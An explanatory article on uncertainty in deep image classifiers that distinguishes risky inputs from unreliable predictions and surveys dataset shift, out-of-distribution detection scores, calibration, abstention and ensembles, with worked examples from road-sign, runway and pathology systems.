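# Uncertainty in open-world deep learning: telling risky inputs from unreliable predictions

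## What do input risk and prediction reliability mean?

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how much to rely on a model's output. Today it is mainly applied to deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers train a network by giving it examples with known answers and adjusting the parameters until its outputs match. Carmakers use these networks to recognize road signs, and pathologists use them to sort tissue slides. In both uses, a wrong output can hurt someone. The error may come from a problem with the input, such as snow covering a sign, but it can also occur when the input is ordinary. Input-data risk is the danger that an input is degraded, shifted, novel or manipulated, judged from the input itself and its relation to the training data. Prediction reliability is how likely a particular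 output is to be correct, or close enough to correct for its use.

### What a classifier outputs, and what its accuracy leaves out

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Given a picture of a road sign, the network computes a score z for every class, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one: p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The result might be 0.90 for "50 km/h", 0.07 for "80" and 0.03 for "30". The system reports the class with the largest number, and engineers call that number its confidence. The softmax does not ensure that this confidence matches how often the answer is right. Harang and Rudd (2018), in *Towards Principled Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the two match for a two-class network under certain conditions and in the limit of infinite data, but that in practice the score is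 usually not a faithful estimate.

Developers normally report test accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled examples kept out of training. Because this is an average, it can hide large differences between groups of inputs. Suppose a network reads 950 of 1,000 test signs correctly, an accuracy of 95%, and that 900 of the signs are clean and 100 are dirty. It may have read 882 of the clean signs correctly (98%) but only 68 of the dirty ones (68%).

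Tests of intelligent speed assistance, a system mandatory on new cars in the European Union since July 2024, show the same thing on real roads. The system reads limit signs with a camera, combines them with GPS data and displays the current limit. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety body, drove three cars and scored them both by distance and by the points where the limit changed. The worst car displayed the right limit over 91.3% of the distance driven but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best car scored 98.39% and 90.3%. Scoring by distance, as the EU approval test does, gives most of the weight to long stretches where the limit stays the same. Neither score gives the probability that the car will read the next sign correctly in low sun, and both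 measure the whole system, including GPS, rather than the image classifier alone.

Even a well-chosen average predicts performance in use only if the new inputs resemble the test data. Developers usually assume that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fails in an open world, where inputs may come from conditions or classes absent from the training data. In *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models* (2026), Xue, Chung and colleagues give the example of a driving system developed in sunny California and then used on the snowy roads of Alaska. In *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018), Kläs ties any statistical guarantee to a scope, such as the valid signs on German roads as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A model tested for that scope would be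 outside it in the United States. It would also be outside it in Germany from 2017, when the country introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs.

The softmax makes matters worse because its outputs add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Vanderbilt Health gives the example of a network trained to tell African mammals apart, which may label a picture of a South American jaguar as a leopard with high confidence.

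### How an input can be risky

The simplest problem with an input is a poor recording. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) counts low resolution, sensor noise, motion and mechanical stress as measurement error. Kia's manual gives more concrete examples for road signs. Its *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists dirty, bent and partly hidden signs, along with rain, snow and fog. Elsewhere, Kia adds sun glare, weak headlights and errors in the GPS data.

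A value may also be missing, as when the car loses its GPS position. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) treats missing data and data quality as distinct sources of uncertainty, which the literature has largely ignored. It also rejects the common view that model uncertainty is negligible for a sufficiently flexible learner, such as a deep network. That view assumes that every relevant feature is always available and measured without error.

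Other troubles concern whole populations of inputs. Write x for the input, y for the correct answer, and P(x, y) for how often each pair occurs. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in P(x, y) between the old data and the new. The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), where the bar means "given", and the named kinds of shift differ in which factor changes:

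- In covariate shift P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The car now drives mostly at night, but any given picture still shows the sign it always did.
- In label shift, also known as prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. The car moves from the motorway to a town full of 30 signs, each of which looks as it did before.
- In concept shift P(y|x) changes. The authorities give an existing sign a new meaning, so the same picture now has a different right answer.

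The last term has the least settled definition. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) applies it to any change in the relation between input and class, such as a sudden economic change that alters which borrowers default. *Shift Happens* uses it only when P(x|y) and P(y|x) both change while P(x) or P(y) stays the same.

According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift under the paper's assumptions, in which the new examples are unlabeled. In an invented example, half the signs in the training data are 30s and half are 50s, and a crude detector reports "looks like a 3" for 90% of the 30s and 10% of the 50s. In a new town, it reports "looks like a 3" for 70% of all signs. Under label shift, 30s must make up 75% of the town's signs, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25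 = 0.70. Under covariate shift, 90% of the signs that look like a 3 are still 30s, as are 10% of the rest, so 30s make up 66%. The pictures fit both explanations equally well, so someone has to label signs from the new town to tell which is right. Concept shift is even harder to identify because it can leave the pictures unchanged.

An input can also belong to a new class, such as a sign that is not on the network's list, in which case every answer the network can give is wrong. In an adversarial attack, somebody alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that the network fails with high confidence.

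Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for several of these problems, but not always the same ones. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) covers irrelevant inputs, novel classes and domain shift, though it acknowledges that domain shift is not strictly OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) identify novelty, covariate shift and adversarial attacks in the test sets used in the literature. Xue and colleagues call the snow-covered sign OOD, but Guérin and colleagues would classify it as covariate shift because the sign belongs to one of the model's classes.

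There is no natural boundary where inputs become "out of distribution", so where to draw the line is a matter of choice. Guérin and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%.

### Four combinations of input and prediction

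Whether an input is normal and whether the prediction is right are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | A clean, familiar 50 sign, read as 50 | A clean, familiar 50 sign, read as 80 |
| Risky input | A blurred 50 sign, still read as 50 | A clear picture of a sign unknown to the network, confidently read as 50 |

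The brightness experiment gives real examples for most of the table. The network misclassified 6.3% of the unaltered test images, which are as normal as any new input can be. At the strongest brightening, it still classified more than a third of the images correctly, including a picture of a cat. Medicine provides an example of the unknown object. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave slides of other cancers to classifiers that can only choose between two types of lung cancer, and the unprotected classifiers often returned a lung cancer type. The "risky but right" cell is empty for a new class because the classifier has no correct answer to choose.

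Guérin and colleagues formalize the distinction. Let f(x) be the network's answer and Ω(x) the true one. The set D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)} contains every input on which the network is right, and a perfect safety monitor would reject everything outside it. They call D_f the model's scope, whereas Kläs uses "scope" to mean the intended conditions of use. A monitor that instead rejects unfamiliar inputs makes two kinds of mistake. It rejects a blurred sign that the network read correctly, which makes the system less available, and it accepts a clean sign that the network misread, which makes the system less safe.

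The choice of target can reverse a ranking of methods. Standard OOD tests count every familiar image as a good case, including those the network gets wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) criticises this practice as contrary to the purpose of safety. It compares plain softmax confidence with another score, GradNorm, by the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the good cases. Softmax confidence does 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all familiar images count as good, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones do.

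A familiar input can also be hard to classify because it lies where the classes overlap. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) therefore gives two reasons to distrust a single output: the training data do not represent the input, or the input falls in an uncertain region. Its "strong" measure of distrust requires both conditions, while its "weak" measure requires only one. The weak measure may be better for critical applications, though it produces more warnings.

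### Where the distinction comes from

Kläs and Vollmer proposed an early version in 2018 for engineers of safety-critical systems. Kläs's summary describes three layers of uncertainty. Model fit is the error that remains under good conditions. Data quality adds the uncertainty from inputs recorded under poor conditions, such as bad light or low resolution. Scope compliance concerns the likelihood that the model is operating in the setting for which its developers trained and tested it. In the same year, Harang and Rudd divided uncertainty differently, into uncertainty from a model with too little or too much capacity, uncertainty from classes that no classifier could separate using the given features, and "open set" uncertainty from new classes or shifted data.

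In 2022, Zhang, Chan, Yan and Bose divided the risks of AI systems into data-level risks, such as dataset shift and adversarial attack, and model-level risks, such as a misspecified model. Zhang and colleagues used the terms "data trustworthiness" and "model trustworthiness" in TRUECAM, the 2025 lung cancer framework. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university behind much of that work, used the same terms when it announced the journal version. *PaTAS* (2025) separates trust in the input from trust in the network's parameters. Trust in the parameters matters when someone has poisoned the training examples of one class, because the input is then clean and neither it nor the output confidence reveals the problem.

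These divisions do not match. TRUECAM discards a familiar but ambiguous patch of lung tissue to maintain data trustworthiness. Kläs would put the ambiguity under data quality if poor staining caused it, and under model fit if it came from the tissue itself. "Model trustworthiness" in TRUECAM means that the system's sets of possible answers contain the true one in a chosen share of cases. This describes performance across many patients, not the reliability of the prediction for one. Kläs places concept shift under scope compliance, but a check on the input alone can miss it entirely.

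### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The older terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" divide uncertainty in a different way. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the true relation between input and answer were known. If fog reduces a 30 sign and an 80 sign to the same grey disc, no amount of training will enable a model to tell them apart from that picture. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, and more data or a better model could in principle reduce it. A network trained on only three examples of a rare sign has this kind of uncertainty about that sign.

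Many authors call aleatoric uncertainty "data uncertainty" and epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty". *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (2023) lists OOD samples as a cause of model uncertainty. Xue and colleagues also list distribution shift as a cause of model uncertainty, but count imprecise sensors as data uncertainty. These terms can easily confuse readers, because an unknown road sign is a data-level risk in one vocabulary and a source of model uncertainty in the other. Gawlikowski and colleagues mention that some methods avoid the problem by modelling a separate "distributional" uncertainty for regions that the training data do not cover.

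### The common measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a network gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, it is calibrated at that level if 90 are right, and overconfident by 15 points if only 75 are. Checking this takes many cases. As Kläs points out, nobody can evaluate a single uncertainty estimate on its own, since a calibrated network should be wrong one time in ten when it is 90% confident. Even a perfectly calibrated network may not help identify mistakes. For example, a network that reads 80% of signs correctly and assigns 80% confidence to every sign is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *U-Trustworthy Models* (2024) treats the role of calibration in establishing trustworthiness as an open question.

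The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes both faults. In its simplest form, it is the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 confidence contributes 0.01 and a wrong answer at 0.8 contributes 0.64, so the score for the two is 0.325. A constant confidence of 0.5 would give 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three right answers have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Dividing every score by ten would not change this, so a high AUROC is no evidence of calibration. Studies also differ in what they count as "bad". *Epistemic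 Deep Learning* (2025) uses AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates familiar from OOD inputs, while other studies use it to measure how well uncertainty separates right from wrong answers. The four-case table shows that a score could do well at one of these tasks and poorly at the other.

Abstention means that the system refuses to answer, usually passing the case to a person. Suppose a network would misread 10 of 100 signs. If it refuses 12 signs, including 7 it would have misread, it answers the other 88 with 3 errors. The answer rate is 88%, and the error rate among answers falls from 10% to 3.4%, but the system also refuses 5 signs it would have read correctly. In one test of TRUECAM by Zhang and colleagues, the system abstained on about 15 patients, and the number of misclassified patients fell from 14 to fewer than 4. Abstention may not account for all of that drop, because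 TRUECAM also changes the classifier. One of those changes, tested without abstention, raised accuracy per patient from 84.3% to 87.5%.

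## How can the risk in an input be measured?

Every measure of input risk compares a new input with a standard of what is normal. An engineer may set the standard as a rule, such as a limit on brightness, or it may come from the training data. Most measures score one input at a time, but some compare a whole batch of inputs with the training data.

### Checks on the recording itself

The simplest checks need no neural network. Software can test whether the GPS position is missing, whether the camera reports a fault, or whether an image is too dark to use. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can read such rules and possibly certify them. But each rule works only if the relevant condition can be measured and someone knows where to set the limit.

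Dario and colleagues built two such checks for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. One used the aircraft's position and tilt to reject images from outside the normal approach path. The system's specification also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the check could not test for this because the dataset had no record of weather or lighting. When the researchers added fog or blur to the images, the check could not detect the change because the position data stayed the same.

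Their other check measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They recorded how each property was distributed over the training images and rejected any new image with an extreme value, such as one in the outer 1%. This check rejected every image with medium or heavy defocus blur. It did much worse with medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass. The network failed on 38.6% of those images, and the check caught fewer than one in six of the failures. Because the four properties summarize the whole image, they can stay within their usual ranges even when the outline of the runway becomes unusable. They also reveal almost nothing about what the image shows, so a sharp, well-lit picture of an unknown road sign would pass the check.

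### Distance in a network's feature space

Most methods judge an image's content from the classifier's intermediate results. Before the last layer computes the class scores, the network turns the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. Images that the network processes in similar ways have similar features, so an image is suspect if its features are far from those of every training image.

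Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. Write f(x) for the features of image x. For each class c, they compute the average μ_c of the training features. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around those averages. The squared distance from x to class c is

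d_c²(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and the risk score is the smallest of these values over all classes.

Suppose a network has only two features. The average 30 sign has features (0, 0) and the average 50 sign has (10, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Image A has features (3, 0). Its squared distance is 3²/4 = 2.25 from the 30 class and 7²/4 = 12.25 from the 50 class, so its score is the smaller of the two, 2.25. Image B has features (0, 1.5). Its squared distance is 1.5²/0.25 = 9 from the 30 class and 10²/4 + 9 = 34 from the 50 class, so its score is 9. In ordinary distance, B is half as far from the average 30 sign as A is, but it gets the higher score because signs within a class vary much less in the second feature than in the first.

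The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on their network's features and found that they did not. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales each feature list to length one, u = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and finds the distance to the k-th nearest training image:

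r_k(x) = ‖u − u_(k)‖.

If k is 3 and the three closest training images lie at distances 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, the score is 0.40. Developers set the threshold to accept, say, 95% of familiar images, so they need no examples of foreign ones.

Sun and colleagues compared the scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10, using five collections of foreign images. At the 95% threshold, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of the foreign images on average, the Mahalanobis score 38% and plain softmax confidence 58%. But for photographs of house numbers, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 9% and the nearest-neighbour score 28%. For photographs of places, the Mahalanobis score accepted 84% and the nearest-neighbour score 48%. A developer who expected only house numbers would have chosen the Mahalanobis score, despite its worse average.

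### The energy score

The energy score uses the class scores instead of the features. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(z_i/T),

where z_i is the score for class i and T is a constant, usually 1. Higher energy means a more suspicious input.

The energy score keeps information that the softmax discards. Class scores of (12, 5, 4) and (8, 1, 0) both give a confidence of 99.9%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Their energies are −12.0 and −8.0, so the second input looks less familiar. In a real pair of images from Liu and colleagues, the familiar image had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while the foreign image had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. Over six foreign collections, using energy instead of softmax confidence reduced the average share of foreign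 images accepted from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and energy had the lower AUROC on two of the collections.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with how probable the input is, because training tends to lower the energy of familiar images. But training does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to every class score of an image changes its energy without changing the softmax output, and therefore without changing the usual training loss.

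### Why these scores depend on the model

A classifier learns features that help it separate its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on photographs of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A network trained on both animals would probably have given the same photographs different features. The score therefore measures how novel an input is to one model, and it can change when the model is retrained.

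Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem a better formula could solve. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest model they tested, DINOv2, trained on internet-scale image data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new classes. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear method might separate some of the remaining images.

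They also found that most features are irrelevant to any given comparison. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign collection made detection worse on others, and a developer does not know in advance which foreign images the model will receive.

Scores based on the class outputs have another weakness, because uncertainty about the class differs from uncertainty about whether the image is foreign. Many photographs in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so networks are uncertain about their class even though the photographs are familiar. Li and colleagues found that photographs of striped textures, though foreign, produced about as much uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet images.

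A risk measure's dependence on the model can also be useful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the output stage relies on are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. That purpose calls for measuring whether the input is novel to the model in use. Other researchers change the training so that distances between features better reflect distances between inputs.

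### Likelihoods from generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images without using class labels, and many such models can assign each image a likelihood p(x). A low likelihood is an intuitive but unreliable sign of a foreign image. In 2018 and 2019, several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues, found that generative models sometimes gave foreign images higher likelihoods than images of the kind they were trained on.

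Part of the explanation is that the most likely outcome need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. Each sequence with about 60 heads is improbable, but there are so many of them that one nearly always occurs. In the same way, a plain, smooth image can have a higher likelihood than any of the detailed photographs in a training set without resembling them.

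Li and colleagues give a more basic reason. Deciding whether an input is foreign requires the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values an identical curve centred on 2. The values −3 and 3 are equally unlikely under the familiar curve, so a threshold on likelihood would treat them alike. But 3 is about 55 times as likely among foreign values as among familiar ones, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely.

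A better generative model may therefore be a worse detector. When Li and colleagues made a model of ImageNet features fit the familiar data less well, its detection of foreign images steadily improved. They also trained several sizes of a normalizing flow, a type of generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on photographs of faces. The versions that fitted faces best were not consistently the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A modern diffusion model also failed in their tests, although earlier work had blamed the architecture of normalizing flows in particular. Likelihoods may still work for a known kind of foreign input, where someone can model both sides of the ratio.

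### Why a batch can reveal what one input cannot

Suppose 10% of familiar images receive a confidence below 0.5, and the share rises to 20% after conditions change. One image with low confidence is weak evidence of the change, since such images also occur in normal use. In a batch of 100 images, about 10 would normally have low confidence, with a standard deviation of 3. A batch with 20 is more than three standard deviations above that average, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

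Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea with an ImageNet classifier in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*. Each trial was a stream of 4,000 images. In the first half, 1% of the images belonged to classes the network had never seen, and in the second half the share rose to between 2% and 25%. The detector examined the images in batches of 100 and had to find when the share changed, without labels.

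The simplest detector tracked the average softmax confidence and did worst. A better one modelled the confidences in a batch as a bell curve and compared it with the curve for the training data, using a measure of difference called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the batch has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the training data have m and s, the divergence is

log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − 1/2.

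Suppose both means are 0.8, but the standard deviation has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. The simplest detector would find nothing because the mean is unchanged, but the divergence has risen from 0 to 0.22. Jafarzadeh and colleagues used a version adjusted for the fact that confidence cannot exceed 1.

Even the best detector missed 5.68% of the changes when its threshold was set to avoid all false alarms. Some unknown images had the same scores as known ones, and no statistic computed from those scores can separate them. Larger batches made detection more accurate but slower. A batch test cannot identify which images are unknown, so it is more useful for deciding when to retrain or withdraw a model than for deciding whether to trust the model's prediction for the next road sign.

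The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE goes a step further and converts the difference between batches into an expected error rate. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes the procedure for a traffic-sign classifier:

1. Corrupt many of the labelled test images with effects such as blur and fog, and form 1,500 batches of 50 images with decreasing accuracy.
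2. Reduce the network's features to a few main components and measure the statistical distance between each batch and the training data.
3. Fit a curve that gives the error rate for each distance.
4. In use, measure the distance of each new batch and read the expected error from the curve.

Ten batches of ordinary traffic signs received values between 0 and 0.11, while ten batches of house numbers received values between 0.88 and 1.00. For a person detector, familiar images scored at most 0.15 and street scenes from another dataset, Cityscapes, scored about 0.44. The scores clearly separate the two kinds of image, but the 0.44 is harder to interpret because Fraunhofer IESE did not compare it with the detector's actual error on Cityscapes. The method assumes that a new kind of change will reduce accuracy as much as an equally distant batch did during calibration. Testing this assumption requires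 labelled images from the new setting.

### Benchmarks and recent results

Researchers compare scores for single images mainly on a benchmark called OpenOOD. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated "near" foreign images, which belong to new classes but look similar in style, from "far" ones, which also differ clearly in appearance. For CIFAR-10, near images show other everyday objects, while far images include handwritten digits and textures. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to ImageNet and nearly 40 methods, and found that no method performed best on every dataset. They also fixed a flaw in the first version, in which some classes of foreign images used for training appeared again in the test. For ImageNet, they classified collections as near or far by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so "near" images there may not be ones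 a person would consider similar.

The older scores remain competitive. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared methods on the four standard OpenOOD benchmarks and found that only its own new method ranked in the top three on all of them. The nearest-neighbour score and a variant of the Mahalanobis score were among the strongest distance-based methods. The researchers tuned the new method on a separate set of foreign images, which the benchmark's rules allow, but a developer may have no suitable examples. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the energy score reached an average AUROC of 0.88 with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, but it still accepted 57% of foreign images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. A score with a respectable AUROC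 can therefore perform poorly at the threshold a system would use.

OpenOOD was still in use in 2026. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested its method on all of the benchmark's familiar datasets, and *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the near and far tests to vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. These models allow another kind of score, based on how well a picture matches the names of the known classes and, in some methods, the names of other things. If the known classes are road signs, a picture that matches "accordion" better than any of them is probably foreign. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes OpenOOD-VLM, an extension of OpenOOD built to evaluate such methods.

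The meaning of "out-of-distribution" is less clear for models trained on vast collections of captioned pictures. Such a model has probably seen accordions, so calling an accordion out-of-distribution can only mean that "accordion" is not on the list of permitted answers. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually fix the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in advance, then compare detection methods at that boundary without directly comparing how well different models recognize the same concepts.

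### New classes, changed conditions and the cost of false alarms

Most of these benchmark results concern new classes. Changed conditions pose a different problem because the class stays the same, as when a photo of a dog is blurred. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector must accept altered images of known classes along with the familiar ones, while rejecting new classes. Zhang and colleagues found this considerably harder for all the methods they tested.

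Success at detecting new classes is a poor guide to how well a method detects changed conditions. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used the Mahalanobis score to separate clean traffic signs from corrupted ones. Its AUROC was nearly 1 with heavy snow but 0.28 with the lightest snow, so far below 0.5 that the lightly snowy signs usually scored as more familiar than the clean ones. Their own method, which measures how much the network's parameters would have to change to accommodate an image, raised the AUROC for the lightest snow to 0.61. However, it had an advantage because they trained its final detector on both clean and corrupted images.

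The two aims can conflict in training as well. A common technique, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain about images from outside its known classes. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Engineers normally want a network to give the same answer in different light, so its output is a poor signal that the light has changed.

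Rejecting every altered image avoids some errors but can make a system nearly useless, as the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows. The table gives results for their check on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, as percentages of all images in each condition.

| Images | Network wrong | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 |
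| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 |

In heavy fog, the check also rejected nearly all the images, even though the network was right on 70.7% of them. Rejecting everything is reasonable with heavy noise because the network was usually wrong there. Among the unaltered images, the network had misread about 21% of those the check rejected, compared with 20% of all images, so rejecting the same number at random would have been almost as useful.

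Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such conditions are rare in practice. Their specification also excludes fog, so a strict engineer could say that rejecting foggy images is correct, whatever the network would have predicted. But they conclude that the available monitors still reject too many good predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

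Even a perfect detector of foreign inputs would miss some of a network's errors and reject some correct predictions. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector using the true labels of familiar and foreign images, across 27 foreign datasets and two network designs. When the foreign images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the foreign images were altered or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones, and it rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

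Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including the few that the network gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left those out to target errors directly, one feature-based monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

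## How can the reliability of one prediction be measured?

A system can compare an image with its training data before anyone knows what the image shows. Reliability is harder to measure because the right answer is unknown when the network makes its prediction. Even if the answer is found later, it shows only whether that one prediction was right. A reliability of 90% therefore has to describe a group of cases, and every case belongs to many groups.

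Suppose a network reads a speed-limit sign as "50" with a confidence of 0.9 on a snowy night. Among its earlier answers, 1,000 had the same confidence, and 900 were right. Two hundred of the 1,000 came from night drives, and 160 were right. Only five came from snowy nights, and three were right. The reliability of the new prediction is therefore 90%, 80% or 60%, depending on which group is used. The last group resembles the new case most closely, but three right answers out of five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%. The narrowest possible group would contain only the new prediction, and its rate would be either 0% or 100%.

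Every measure of reliability therefore requires choosing a group, even if its developers don't state the choice. Calibration groups answers by confidence, so answers about a clean sign and a snowy one are counted together if the model gave both a confidence of 0.9. Other methods group an input with similar training cases, which requires someone to decide what counts as similar.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

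The largest softmax probability is the measure that needs the least extra computation, because the network already produces it. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes it as a strong and widely used baseline for deciding when to abstain. The main fault of this measure is that it is often poorly calibrated.

Temperature scaling corrects the number after training. It divides every class score by a constant T before the softmax:

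p(k) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out dataset as probable as possible. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. For example, class scores of (4, 2, 1) give a confidence of 0.84 at T = 1 and 0.63 at T = 2, but the predicted class stays the same. The method takes almost no computation because it fits only one number.

Temperature scaling does little to help find errors. In a two-class network, changing the temperature T doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, but with more classes it can. For example, suppose one image has a single close rival class, whose score is 1 below the top score, and another has ten rivals that are each 5 below. Raising T from 1 to 3 lowers the first image's confidence from 0.73 to 0.58 and the second's from 0.94 to 0.35, so their order reverses.

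A single temperature T also cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. If a network is overconfident about snowy signs and underconfident about clean ones, the best T may make its confidence match its accuracy on average but leave both groups miscalibrated. New conditions may require a different T, and finding it requires new labels.

### Ensembles and other kinds of retraining

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, that engineers train from different random starting values. The system averages their softmax outputs and can also measure how much they disagree. One measure of disagreement is the variance of their outputs. Another is the mutual information,

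I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m),

where p_m is the output of network m, p̄ is the average over all M networks, and H(p) = −Σ_k p(k) log₂ p(k) is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable.

Suppose two networks choose between "50" and "80". For image A, one gives "50" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. For image B, both give it 0.5. The average probability is 0.5 for both images, so the entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit in each case. But the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree, is 0.53 bits for A and 0 for B. A system that abstained only when the networks disagreed would still classify B, even though it could only guess between the two labels.

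*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes ensembles as still among the strongest baselines for calibration and OOD detection, citing a large 2019 comparison in which they outperformed other methods under dataset shift. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training and use by the number of networks. Engineers can reduce the training computation by saving copies of one network at several points during training, one of the approaches in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). With either method, the networks share their training data and usually their design, so they can all make the same mistake, and an answer that is stable across them may still be wrong.

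*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) repeats the whole training procedure and records the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks. Models with similar average performance differed in how stable their predictions were for individuals. If a patient's predicted risk ranges from 0.10 to 0.40 across these models and doctors treat above 0.20, whether the patient is treated may depend on which version the hospital installed.

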